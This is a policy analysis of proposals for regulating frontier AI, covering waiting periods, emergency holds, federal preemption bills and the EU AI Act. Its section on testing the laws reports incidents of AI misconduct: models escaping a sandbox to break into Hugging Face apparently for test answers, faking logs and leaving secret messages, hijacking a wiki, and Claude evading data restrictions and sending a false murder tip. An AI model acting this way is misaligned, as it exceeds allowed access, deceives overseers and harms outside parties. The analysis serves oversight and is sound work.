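*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal that would let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." Mandatory testing plus a power to block is weaker than licensing, because a developer could go ahead unless the government stopped it. A statute would have to specify what happens if the tests are unfinished on the planned release date.

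Amodei would use a different default for AI that helps build AI. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could substantially extend this wait. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which still lets it use the model for safety and security work.

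A wait of this kind would delay progress by only a few months, according to two estimates. Lifland's median estimate is a delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The two estimates are not independent, since both rely on modeling by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works.

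Gould and Bostock contrast these delays with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain from slowing down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it." If the purpose is to gain years, the critics are right that the wait is too short. But the wait could also give evaluators time to find a hidden flaw before the model helps train its successor. How well this worked would depend on what evaluators could test in 60 days, which the estimates do not measure.

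The word "significantly" also creates a loophole, because a developer could divide one large advance into ten small ones and argue that none of them triggered the wait. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. A drafter could close the loophole by defining "significantly" relative to the last model that completed a wait, so that small improvements would add up until they triggered a new wait.

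*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that developers should prove their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. Under that rule, a developer without convincing evidence would have to stop, even if the regulator had found nothing wrong. Amodei's proposal would also block models that reach capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Lifland would instead cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, so officials would not have to judge each model's safety.

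### Internal use

The FDA has power over drug companies mainly because it controls their access to the market. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, asks whether an AI regulator should also cover systems that a company builds only for its own use. The institute points out that Walmart would then count as an AI company.

A law that covers internal use of AI could reach companies like Walmart, but a compute or spending trigger would exclude their ordinary systems. Exempting internal use altogether would be worse, because a frontier model can write code, run experiments and act on the developer's own network for months before any customer sees it. A law that applied only at release would also give a developer a reason to keep its most dangerous model in house.

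Device law sets different rules for testing a product and selling it. A company that wants to test a risky unapproved device on patients may generally begin 30 days after applying to FDA, unless the agency objects. It also needs approval from a committee that protects research subjects. Selling the device requires a further decision from FDA. An AI statute could likewise set a waiting period for internal use and require approval only before a developer publishes a model's weights. A waiting period might also be enough for a model that customers use through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch the model off.

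### Emergency holds

A regulator with a waiting period will sometimes learn of a danger after the period has ended. It then needs the power to stop the model immediately, before proving its case. The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models had that effect, but it had no end date, and the company had no scheduled hearing.

FDA's power to detain medical devices is more limited. An inspector who has reason to believe that a device violates certain rules can order the company not to move it, but only for 20 days, or 30 if the agency needs longer to go to court. If the owner appeals, FDA must confirm or cancel the detention within five days. To keep the device off the market after the detention ends, the agency has to persuade a judge.

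Anthropic proposed a narrower blocking power in a draft bill that Politico obtained in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department.

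These limits would prevent an order based on a minor weakness. But the word "imminent" could also prevent the government from acting on a model that might help build a dangerous successor in six months. Amodei's phrase from November, "unacceptable risk," would cover that case but leave far more to officials' judgment. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks, but would still give the government the power to act.

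A statute could require less evidence for a short hold than for a lasting ban. For instance, an agency with credible evidence of a serious risk could stop a model for 14 days if it gave the developer written reasons within two days. To extend the hold, it would have to show a court that the risk met a higher standard. If the agency did nothing, a hosted model could return to service on day 15. For a planned release of weights, the hold should continue until the court rules, because the release cannot be undone. The statute should also give the court a deadline.

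### The case against prior approval

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially when they sell a single family of models. Businesses that adapt many small models for their own use could not spread the costs in the same way.

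Delay can hurt a small company more than fees do. A start-up with six months of funding spends half of it during a 90-day wait, while a large company can keep selling its older models. Fee discounts for small businesses, like the FDA's, don't shorten the wait.

How well the charge fits depends on which companies the law covers. Parekh reports that Amodei's November framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The October draft bill was broader. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's objection that its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He had a point, since many models already exceed the EU's identical threshold. A higher threshold would answer his objection but exempt more small models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, particularly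 ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Liability lets companies release products without waiting for approval and makes them pay for any harm those products cause. It works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth and victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that following the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits.

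Another objection is that a wait would help China catch up. Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centers and distillation, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). This may be enough for a wait of a few months, but it is less convincing for a delay of years, since Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Lifland believes reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years and probably require an agreement with China.

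The free speech objection is strongest against a rule that forbids release until an agency approves and gives the agency no deadline. FDA keeps a device off the market even after missing its own deadline for a decision. If courts treat such a rule for AI models as a prior restraint and so insist on prompt decisions, that practice might be unconstitutional for AI models. A fixed waiting period is easier to defend because the developer can release the model once it ends. The AI Now Institute suggests that a law triggered by sale might also be safer than one triggered by marketing, which is itself speech. Limits on using a model for internal research are less like a restriction on publishing, though they could still be challenged.

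The objection about capacity applies to every default, but the effects of staff shortages differ. FDA's device center has roughly 22 percent fewer staff than in 2024, according to MedDeviceGuide, a trade site. Such cuts make companies wait longer under an approval rule, while under a waiting period they leave the public with weaker reviews. Weaker reviews may attract less attention than delays because no company's product is late.

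The projections that Crowell & Moring cited imply that between 2027 and 2030, AI developers will add an average of 57 models a year trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each review took 150 days, the agency would have about 23 open at any time (57 × 150/365), or about nine if reviews took 60 days. A well-paid specialist staff could handle that many, but not if every update to each model also needed a full review. Approving routine changes in advance would therefore do more to make licensing workable than modestly increasing staff.

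Fees from developers could pay for the reviewers, but that would create another risk of capture. MedDeviceGuide estimates that user fees supply about 35 to 40 percent of the budget of FDA's device center. The AI Now Institute objects that FDA negotiates its fees with the industry every five years and then reports to companies on how it spent them and whether it met its deadlines. Anthropic's draft bill would go further by letting developers pay their evaluators directly, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Congress could weaken that incentive by collecting a levy from all large developers and having the agency assign the evaluators.

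The institute nevertheless considers control over market entry essential to the FDA's power. It argues that ordinary penalties "amount to little more than a budget line" for the largest technology companies. Prior approval also makes the developer produce evidence before it can earn anything from the model, whereas an agency that acts after release has to find the evidence itself while the developer's revenue and customer base grow.

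## Dividing authority with states and other agencies

A statute that creates an AI regulator has to specify what states and other federal agencies may still do. Otherwise, every state could require its own license for a federally licensed model, or a second federal agency could stop the model under another law. In the United States, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. If Congress does not state how far a statute displaces state law, judges have to infer it, which is partly why the appeals courts split over Kalshi's sports contracts.

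Legislators have five main tools for dividing authority:

| Tool | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive jurisdiction | Only the named body may regulate the matter | The CFTC's authority over swaps on registered exchanges |
| Express preemption | The statute describes the state laws it displaces | A ban on state rules about how companies train AI models |
| Federal minimum | States may set stricter rules but not looser ones | The federal minimum wage |
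| Savings clause | The statute lists state laws or powers that survive | An exception for state laws protecting children |
| Duty to consult | One body must hear another before it acts | A commerce secretary who must ask an expert office before stopping a model |

A duty to consult lets the other body give its views but not block a decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, the commerce secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security before issuing an emergency order, but explicitly does not need the under secretary's agreement.

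### Gaps and overlaps

Preemption can leave a product with no effective regulator if Congress takes power from the states without giving federal agencies enough. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 did this with swaps. It put most privately traded swaps beyond the regular oversight of the CFTC and the SEC, and also stopped states from applying their gambling laws to them. These included credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. In September 2008 the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on the swaps it had sold, and the government rescued it with an $85 billion loan. States might never have used gambling laws against AIG, but Congress had removed that option and did not replace it with federal regulation until 2010.

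A gap can also open when a federal agency has enough power but does not use it. The CFTC left its power over sports contracts unused while claiming that states could not act.

Agencies with overlapping powers can make uncoordinated demands on the same developer. In 2026 the Defense Department acted against Anthropic over restrictions on its models, and the Commerce Department acted against it over a reported weakness in the models' safeguards. The departments were worried about different users, so a developer could in theory satisfy both, but no statute required either department to consider the other's demands.

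### Uniform rules or state experiments

The case for national rules is stronger for training a model than for using one. A developer trains a model once and then offers it everywhere, so it cannot easily follow a different training rule in each state. The strictest large state could therefore set the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere have no say in its legislature. A White House framework from March 2026 calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would let states keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI.

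So far, however, the states with frontier laws have mostly avoided a patchwork. New York rewrote its definitions to match California's, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers still face different deadlines and officials, but they can often satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest version of a requirement.

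Supporters of state authority argue that states act while Congress is stuck, and that Congress can learn from them. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill with third-party oversight of developers in May 2026, and a federal draft with licensed auditors followed in June. However, states cannot learn much from comparing rates of catastrophe if catastrophes are very rare, although they can compare how well developers write safety reports. A lax rule in one state could also mainly harm people in other states.

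Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that preemption would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposes a useful test, that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts."

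### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft on June 4. It would write existing federal AI programs into statute, including CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model."

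Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes CAISI's task as making voluntary standards and guidelines, and most of the duties listed in the draft are of that kind. But CAISI would also gain some compulsory powers. It would license independent auditors, whom developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire twice a year. It could order extra audits, for example after a serious incident, and refer violations to the attorney general, but it could not block a release. It could charge fees up to the cost of this work, on top of an authorized $100 million a year.

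The draft would also bar any government from using information that a company shares with CAISI under its list of duties to regulate the activity the information concerns. This responds to the risk, which the June export order exposed, that voluntary testing might supply evidence for a compulsory order. However, if a company gave CAISI evidence of a serious danger, officials could not use it to restrict that company's model. The clause may also weaken the audits. Because reviewing audit reports is on the same list, a developer could argue that officials may not use the reports against it, though the draft's separate enforcement provisions suggest that the sponsors did not intend this.

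The draft's preemption of state law covers every AI model, but its federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties apply only to the richest of those developers. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which the draft itself would not require. The draft would also displace part of a California law on watermarking, for which CAISI would develop voluntary guidelines.

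The draft's effect on state frontier laws is less clear. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them, while Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them, a word that has no separate legal effect in the draft. The text partly supports both accounts. A state could no longer tell a developer how to assess a model before release, but a savings clause protects state laws on anything that happens "upon or after" deployment, so a duty to report an incident involving a released model might survive.

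It is unclear whether internal use counts as development or deployment. For preemption, the draft defines deploying a model as making it "available for use", but does not specify whether the users must be outside the company. If researchers at a laboratory start using a new model to write code, a state could argue that deployment has begun and that the state may therefore regulate. The laboratory would reply that the model is still in development. The draft's main definition of "deploy" requires a third party, so the sponsors could settle the question by choosing one definition for the whole Act.

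The dates create another gap. Preemption has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks and hire their first auditors:

| Time after enactment | State laws on AI development | Federal frameworks and audits |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Suspended | Not yet required |
| Second and third years | Suspended | Required |
| After three years | Enforceable again | Expired |

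Some federal duties, including reports on newly released models, would start earlier. But the main federal duties would apply to developers for only two of the three years in which states could not impose their own. A drafter could close this gap by starting preemption on the day the main federal duties take effect.

The expiry dates are better designed. Preemption, the frontier duties and CAISI's statute would all end together unless Congress renewed them, so a deadlock would return authority to the states rather than leave them preempted with no frontier duties in force. CAISI could probably continue under the Commerce Department's general powers, as it does now. State laws already on the books would probably revive without a new vote. In the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court held that state insolvency laws took effect again once Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy act that had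 displaced them. It is less certain that a law passed during the three years would take effect, because the draft forbids states to "establish" such laws at all. Adding a sentence that states which laws revive, and when, would avoid litigation over the question.

LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

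### The FRONTIER Act

In July, the sponsors turned the frontier part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that states would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on government purchases.

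| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically regulate AI development | Developers' duties on three subjects |
| Main regulator | CAISI | Under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Federal power to stop a dangerous model | None added | Emergency order by the commerce secretary |
| End of preemption | After three years | No date in the sponsors' summary |
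| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced, not passed |

The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the bill an improvement but still wants critical changes and objects that it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

Even this clause reaches beyond the federal duties, because its text refers to "an AI model", not only to frontier models. The federal duties would not apply to a small company whose distilled model is far below 10²⁶ operations, but a state still could not make that company disclose its catastrophic risks. A court might limit the clause by relying on its headings, which mention frontier AI, but Congress could more simply confine preemption to developers who have federal duties.

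The gap could also grow, because the under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If the under secretary raised the compute threshold to 10²⁷ operations, a developer whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ would leave the federal system, yet its state could not require the reports it no longer had to file. The bill requires the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, so opponents would have grounds to challenge a careless increase, but they would have no remedy under the bill if smaller models became dangerous.

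States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on the three subjects, and it is also unclear whether "new" covers obligations already in force. Trahan's office names the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, but California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that preemption could remain permanently even if a court strikes down the federal duties, because nothing ties the two together. The risk is real because American courts usually keep the rest of a statute when they strike down one part, and disclosure rules are an obvious target for a free speech challenge. Adding a sentence to the statute that ends preemption if the duties end would solve the problem.

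The bill also depends on an office that does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions establishes the under secretary, who would have 180 days to issue several sets of rules. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, one supporter says state laws should stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The sponsors' summary does not mention CAISI, which would presumably keep testing models in the same department as the new regulator, without a statute of its own.

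Under both proposals, state attorneys general provide some protection against federal inaction. They could choose to receive developers' reports, and they could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. This keeps a single set of rules but lets more than one official enforce them. The protection is incomplete, because a federal lawsuit would put a state's lawsuit on hold, and a state cannot enforce a rule that the under secretary never writes.

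The FRONTIER Act divides power among federal agencies too. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground by any other means. This limit looks like a direct response to the export order against Anthropic, but it might not have prevented that order, because it applies only when officials cite catastrophic risk. If they instead cited foreign access to a sensitive technology, they could still try to use the export statute.

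In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December, and the bill will lapse in January unless it passes before then.

### The November House plans and the Senate

Two House plans of November 2026 would instead preserve stronger state laws, though neither plan has become law. Under a federal minimum of this kind, a developer would follow the national rule and any stricter state requirements. The stronger state laws would not have to be revived later, because Congress would not have suspended them.

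Deciding whether a state or federal law is stronger can be difficult. A state might require incident reports within three days but only from the largest developers, while the federal rule allows fifteen days and covers all developers. A court could find the state law stronger on timing but weaker on coverage. Congress could avoid the comparison by letting states add any duty, as long as developers can comply with both state and federal rules.

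Senate Republicans have been pressing for a national framework that would displace state laws, Biometric Update reports. The White House version would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." That standard is harder to apply than a list of preempted subjects, since a judge would have to weigh the burden each law imposes, and developers and states would not know which laws were preempted until someone sued. The Senate rejected one form of preemption in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill that created no federal safety duties for developers.

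Establishing CAISI in law has been less controversial than preempting state laws. In 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to do this for CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. The Great American AI Act draft takes its text on CAISI from a successor to that bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Congress could pass such provisions without preempting any state law. This would protect CAISI's mission from changes by the next commerce secretary and leave the argument about state powers for later.

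### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act divides authority mainly by what a company supplies. The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has exclusive power to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning the products people use. The Act often gives this job to a regulator that already knows the field. Financial supervisors generally oversee AI that banks use in their regulated services, while existing product safety authorities oversee AI in products such as medical devices.

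Suppose a Spanish bank uses a system built on another company's general-purpose model to decide who gets a loan. The AI Office supervises the model's provider. Once the EU AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk uses apply, a financial supervisor would check the lending system, and the data protection authority would still enforce privacy law. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise both.

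This arrangement puts scarce technical staff in one place and keeps decisions about lending with people who understand banks. But the financial supervisor might find that the lending system treats some applicants unfairly and need information about the underlying model, which the AI Office oversees, to find out why. The Act therefore lets a national authority that cannot get this information ask the AI Office for help, and the office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

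The EU's AI Act also generally prevents member states from imposing their own restrictions on AI systems in the areas it covers, but it lets them keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. Uniform rules still depend on national enforcement, and several member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their enforcement authorities.

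## Testing a draft mandate against unforeseen capabilities

After settling the definition, the update clause, the default rule and the division of authority, a drafter still needs to know how they work together. One way to test this is to pick a capability that the text does not mention and work out what each official could do about it. Three events of 2026 make good test cases because California and the EU had both enacted their laws on frontier models before the events became public.

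### The procedure

The test starts with a short description of the event, covering what the model did, whether anyone outside the company could use it, how much computation went into its training, and who had suffered harm. The reviewer then answers six questions and writes down the clause that decides each answer.

1. Does the law cover the model or its developer?
2. Must anyone tell the regulator, and by when?
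3. What may the regulator do on the first day?
4. What would it take to extend the law to this capability?
5. Would the regulator's action survive in court?
6. Who can act if the regulator does not?

If no clause answers a question, the answer is "nothing" or "nobody", even if a sensible official would find a way to act. Two people should work separately, one trying to bring the event under the law and the other trying to keep it out, as a company's lawyers would. If they reach different answers from the same clause, it is ambiguous. They should then change one fact at a time, such as the model's release date or the amount of harm, and note which changes alter an answer.

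### Three events

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government promptly, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They kept their methods secret, whereas in July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described attacks that did not affect any system in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency has disputed reports that it asked for a pause.

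In the second event, Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that in one case Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, writing "I may have information regarding this case". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models.

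The third is laboratories' practice of using AI to build its successors, sometimes with models that no customer has seen. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, though people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In the test case, a new in-house model greatly speeds up a laboratory's research and nothing goes wrong.

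### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by keeping the model in house. But it requires developers to report only incidents that involve a frontier model, meaning one above the compute threshold. If Haiku 4.5 is below that threshold, its developer was "encouraged, but not required" to report the false tip, and the same would have been true if the tip had led to someone's death.

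A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury."
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- Developers lose control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury."
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

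The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The harm threshold is high. As in the FRONTIER Act, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision."

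The cryptography case exposes a gap in that list, which covers a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself but not one that helps a person carry one out. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break a bank's encryption and steals $2 billion. If the criminal supervised the model throughout, the cyberattack clause does not apply, and the clause on expert help covers only weapons.

An incident at OpenAI shows how officials read these clauses. In the summer of 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated network and broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident don't cover the attack because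 they require death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the lack of a reporting requirement partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion appears only in the clause on the fourth kind, deception.

Whether the deception clause applies is less clear than the official's answer suggests. Later in August, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. The two testers would then have to argue about whether the deception "materially increased" a catastrophic risk, and the statute provides no way to measure that.

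SB 53 handles in-house research better than most laws do. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The developer must also explain in its published safety framework how it manages that risk, and it can be fined for not following the framework. But faster research is not itself a catastrophic risk under the law's definition, so a laboratory could double its pace of research without having to tell the state.

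### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act does not set a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

The EU's harm threshold is much lower than California's. According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. However, the definition refers to an "AI system", the finished product, while the duty to report falls on the provider of a model. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains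 the reporting duty for high-risk systems but expressly excludes the duty for models.

Whether the Act covers a model depends more on its release date than on the harm involved. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market." By that wording, the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were outside the rules. The Commission could point to another clause, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of their models. A provider would answer that this clause applies only to models that already meet the definition.

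An incident at OpenAI shows how the two laws differ. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI filed an incident report with the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, while Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover the episode. But outside researchers discovered the hijacking, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI has also said that it never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so it could argue that it did not have to report that attack to the EU, even though it was the more serious of the two incidents.

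### Results

| Question | Law | Weakness in cryptography | Claude on real websites | In-house AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered? | California | Yes, above the compute threshold | Developer yes, smaller models perhaps not | Yes, above the compute threshold |
| | EU | Probably not before release | Yes, if released and of systemic risk | Disputed before release |
| Duty to report? | California | No | No, since nobody was hurt | Summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months |
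| | EU | No | No, unless the harm was serious | Probably not |
| Powers on the first day? | California | None to stop the work | None to stop the tests | None to stop the use |
| | EU | Probably none | Demand documents | Disputed |
| Extending the law? | California | New statute | New statute | New statute |
| | EU | Amending law | Amending law | Amending law |
| Would action survive in court? | California | No power to use | A fine for not reporting would probably fail | A fine for withholding a summary would probably stand |
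| | EU | An order would probably fail | A demand for documents would probably stand | Uncertain |
| Who else can act? | California | Federal agencies | Prosecutors, under hacking laws | Nobody with a clear power |
| | EU | National governments, on security grounds | Prosecutors, under hacking laws | Nobody with a clear power |

As the row on extending the law shows, California's yearly review of SB 53 covers only which models and developers the law regulates. It leaves out "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk", the two definitions that failed the test. When critics attacked the law after the Hugging Face incident, a spokeswoman for Governor Gavin Newsom replied that it "was designed to be updated." The EU's update powers have the same gap, since the Commission can change the compute threshold but not the definition of a serious incident.

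The last question also has weak answers. Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for penalties under SB 53, and he has announced an investigation of the OpenAI attack. Members of Congress can write to a company, as the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) did in August to ask Anthropic for the logs of some earlier security incidents, but the company does not have to answer. SB 53's main whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a cryptographer who found a dangerous weakness might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

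In the cryptography case, the laboratories told the government what they had found, and the government warned the public to adopt safer encryption. VandeHei praises this as "smart, proactive thinking." It worked because the companies wanted to cooperate, but a laboratory that kept its discovery quiet would not have broken either law.

### Repairing the reporting clause

The obvious fix is to require reports of dangerous events that have not yet hurt anyone. Under US aviation rules, an airline must immediately notify investigators of an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if everyone lands safely. An AI statute could similarly require reports of unauthorized access to another organization's computers, escape from an isolated network, and tampering with logs.

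California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the current law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security problem. That is reasonable, because an office that received a separate report of every minor episode, such as Anthropic's example of Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool, could miss another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. A statute could require companies to report within days when a model enters someone else's system, and to submit a quarterly count of lesser episodes.

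Reports of discoveries need more care, because a spy could steal any copy of a report about broken encryption. Such a report should go to one federal office that can protect it. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, but it sends them to an emergency services office, which is poorly suited to safeguarding a method for attacking the internet.

Companies and legislators have started to respond. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. On December 7, state legislators introduced several bills. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes one of them, AB 1, as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. Another, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research and delay their use of new models for that research. SB 27 would therefore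 give California a power over the third event, for which it now receives only a summary.

### Signs that a mandate is failing

Testing a draft mandate cannot show how officials will behave after it is enacted. The financial cases suggest four signs to watch for, and a legislature can require the regulator to publish data on each.

**Agencies use guidance in place of rules.** Reviewers can count the enforcement cases and license decisions that rely on a duty found only in guidance, and the years that pass before the agency turns that duty into a rule. The SEC relied on its 2017 report on The DAO for nine years before it proposed rules for token sales. The count should exclude guidance that only explains a rule but include informal requests, though these are harder to find. VandeHei reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares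 to "a secret regulatory regime." A statute could require agencies to log every request to delay a model or stop research, and to share the log confidentially with a congressional committee.

**Firms design products to fall outside a definition.** A regulator can detect this by looking for models bunched just below a threshold, as economists look for taxpayers bunched just below the income at which a tax rate rises. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the distribution of models away from it suggests that five should fall between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, but the regulator finds 12. If models arrive independently, chance alone would produce 12 or more only about once in 180 times. If the regulator expected one model and found three, chance would produce three or more about once in 12 times, so the method is weak while there are few frontier models. It also misses distilled models far below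 the threshold. To detect those, the regulator can count the uncovered models that score as well as covered ones on tests of dangerous capabilities.

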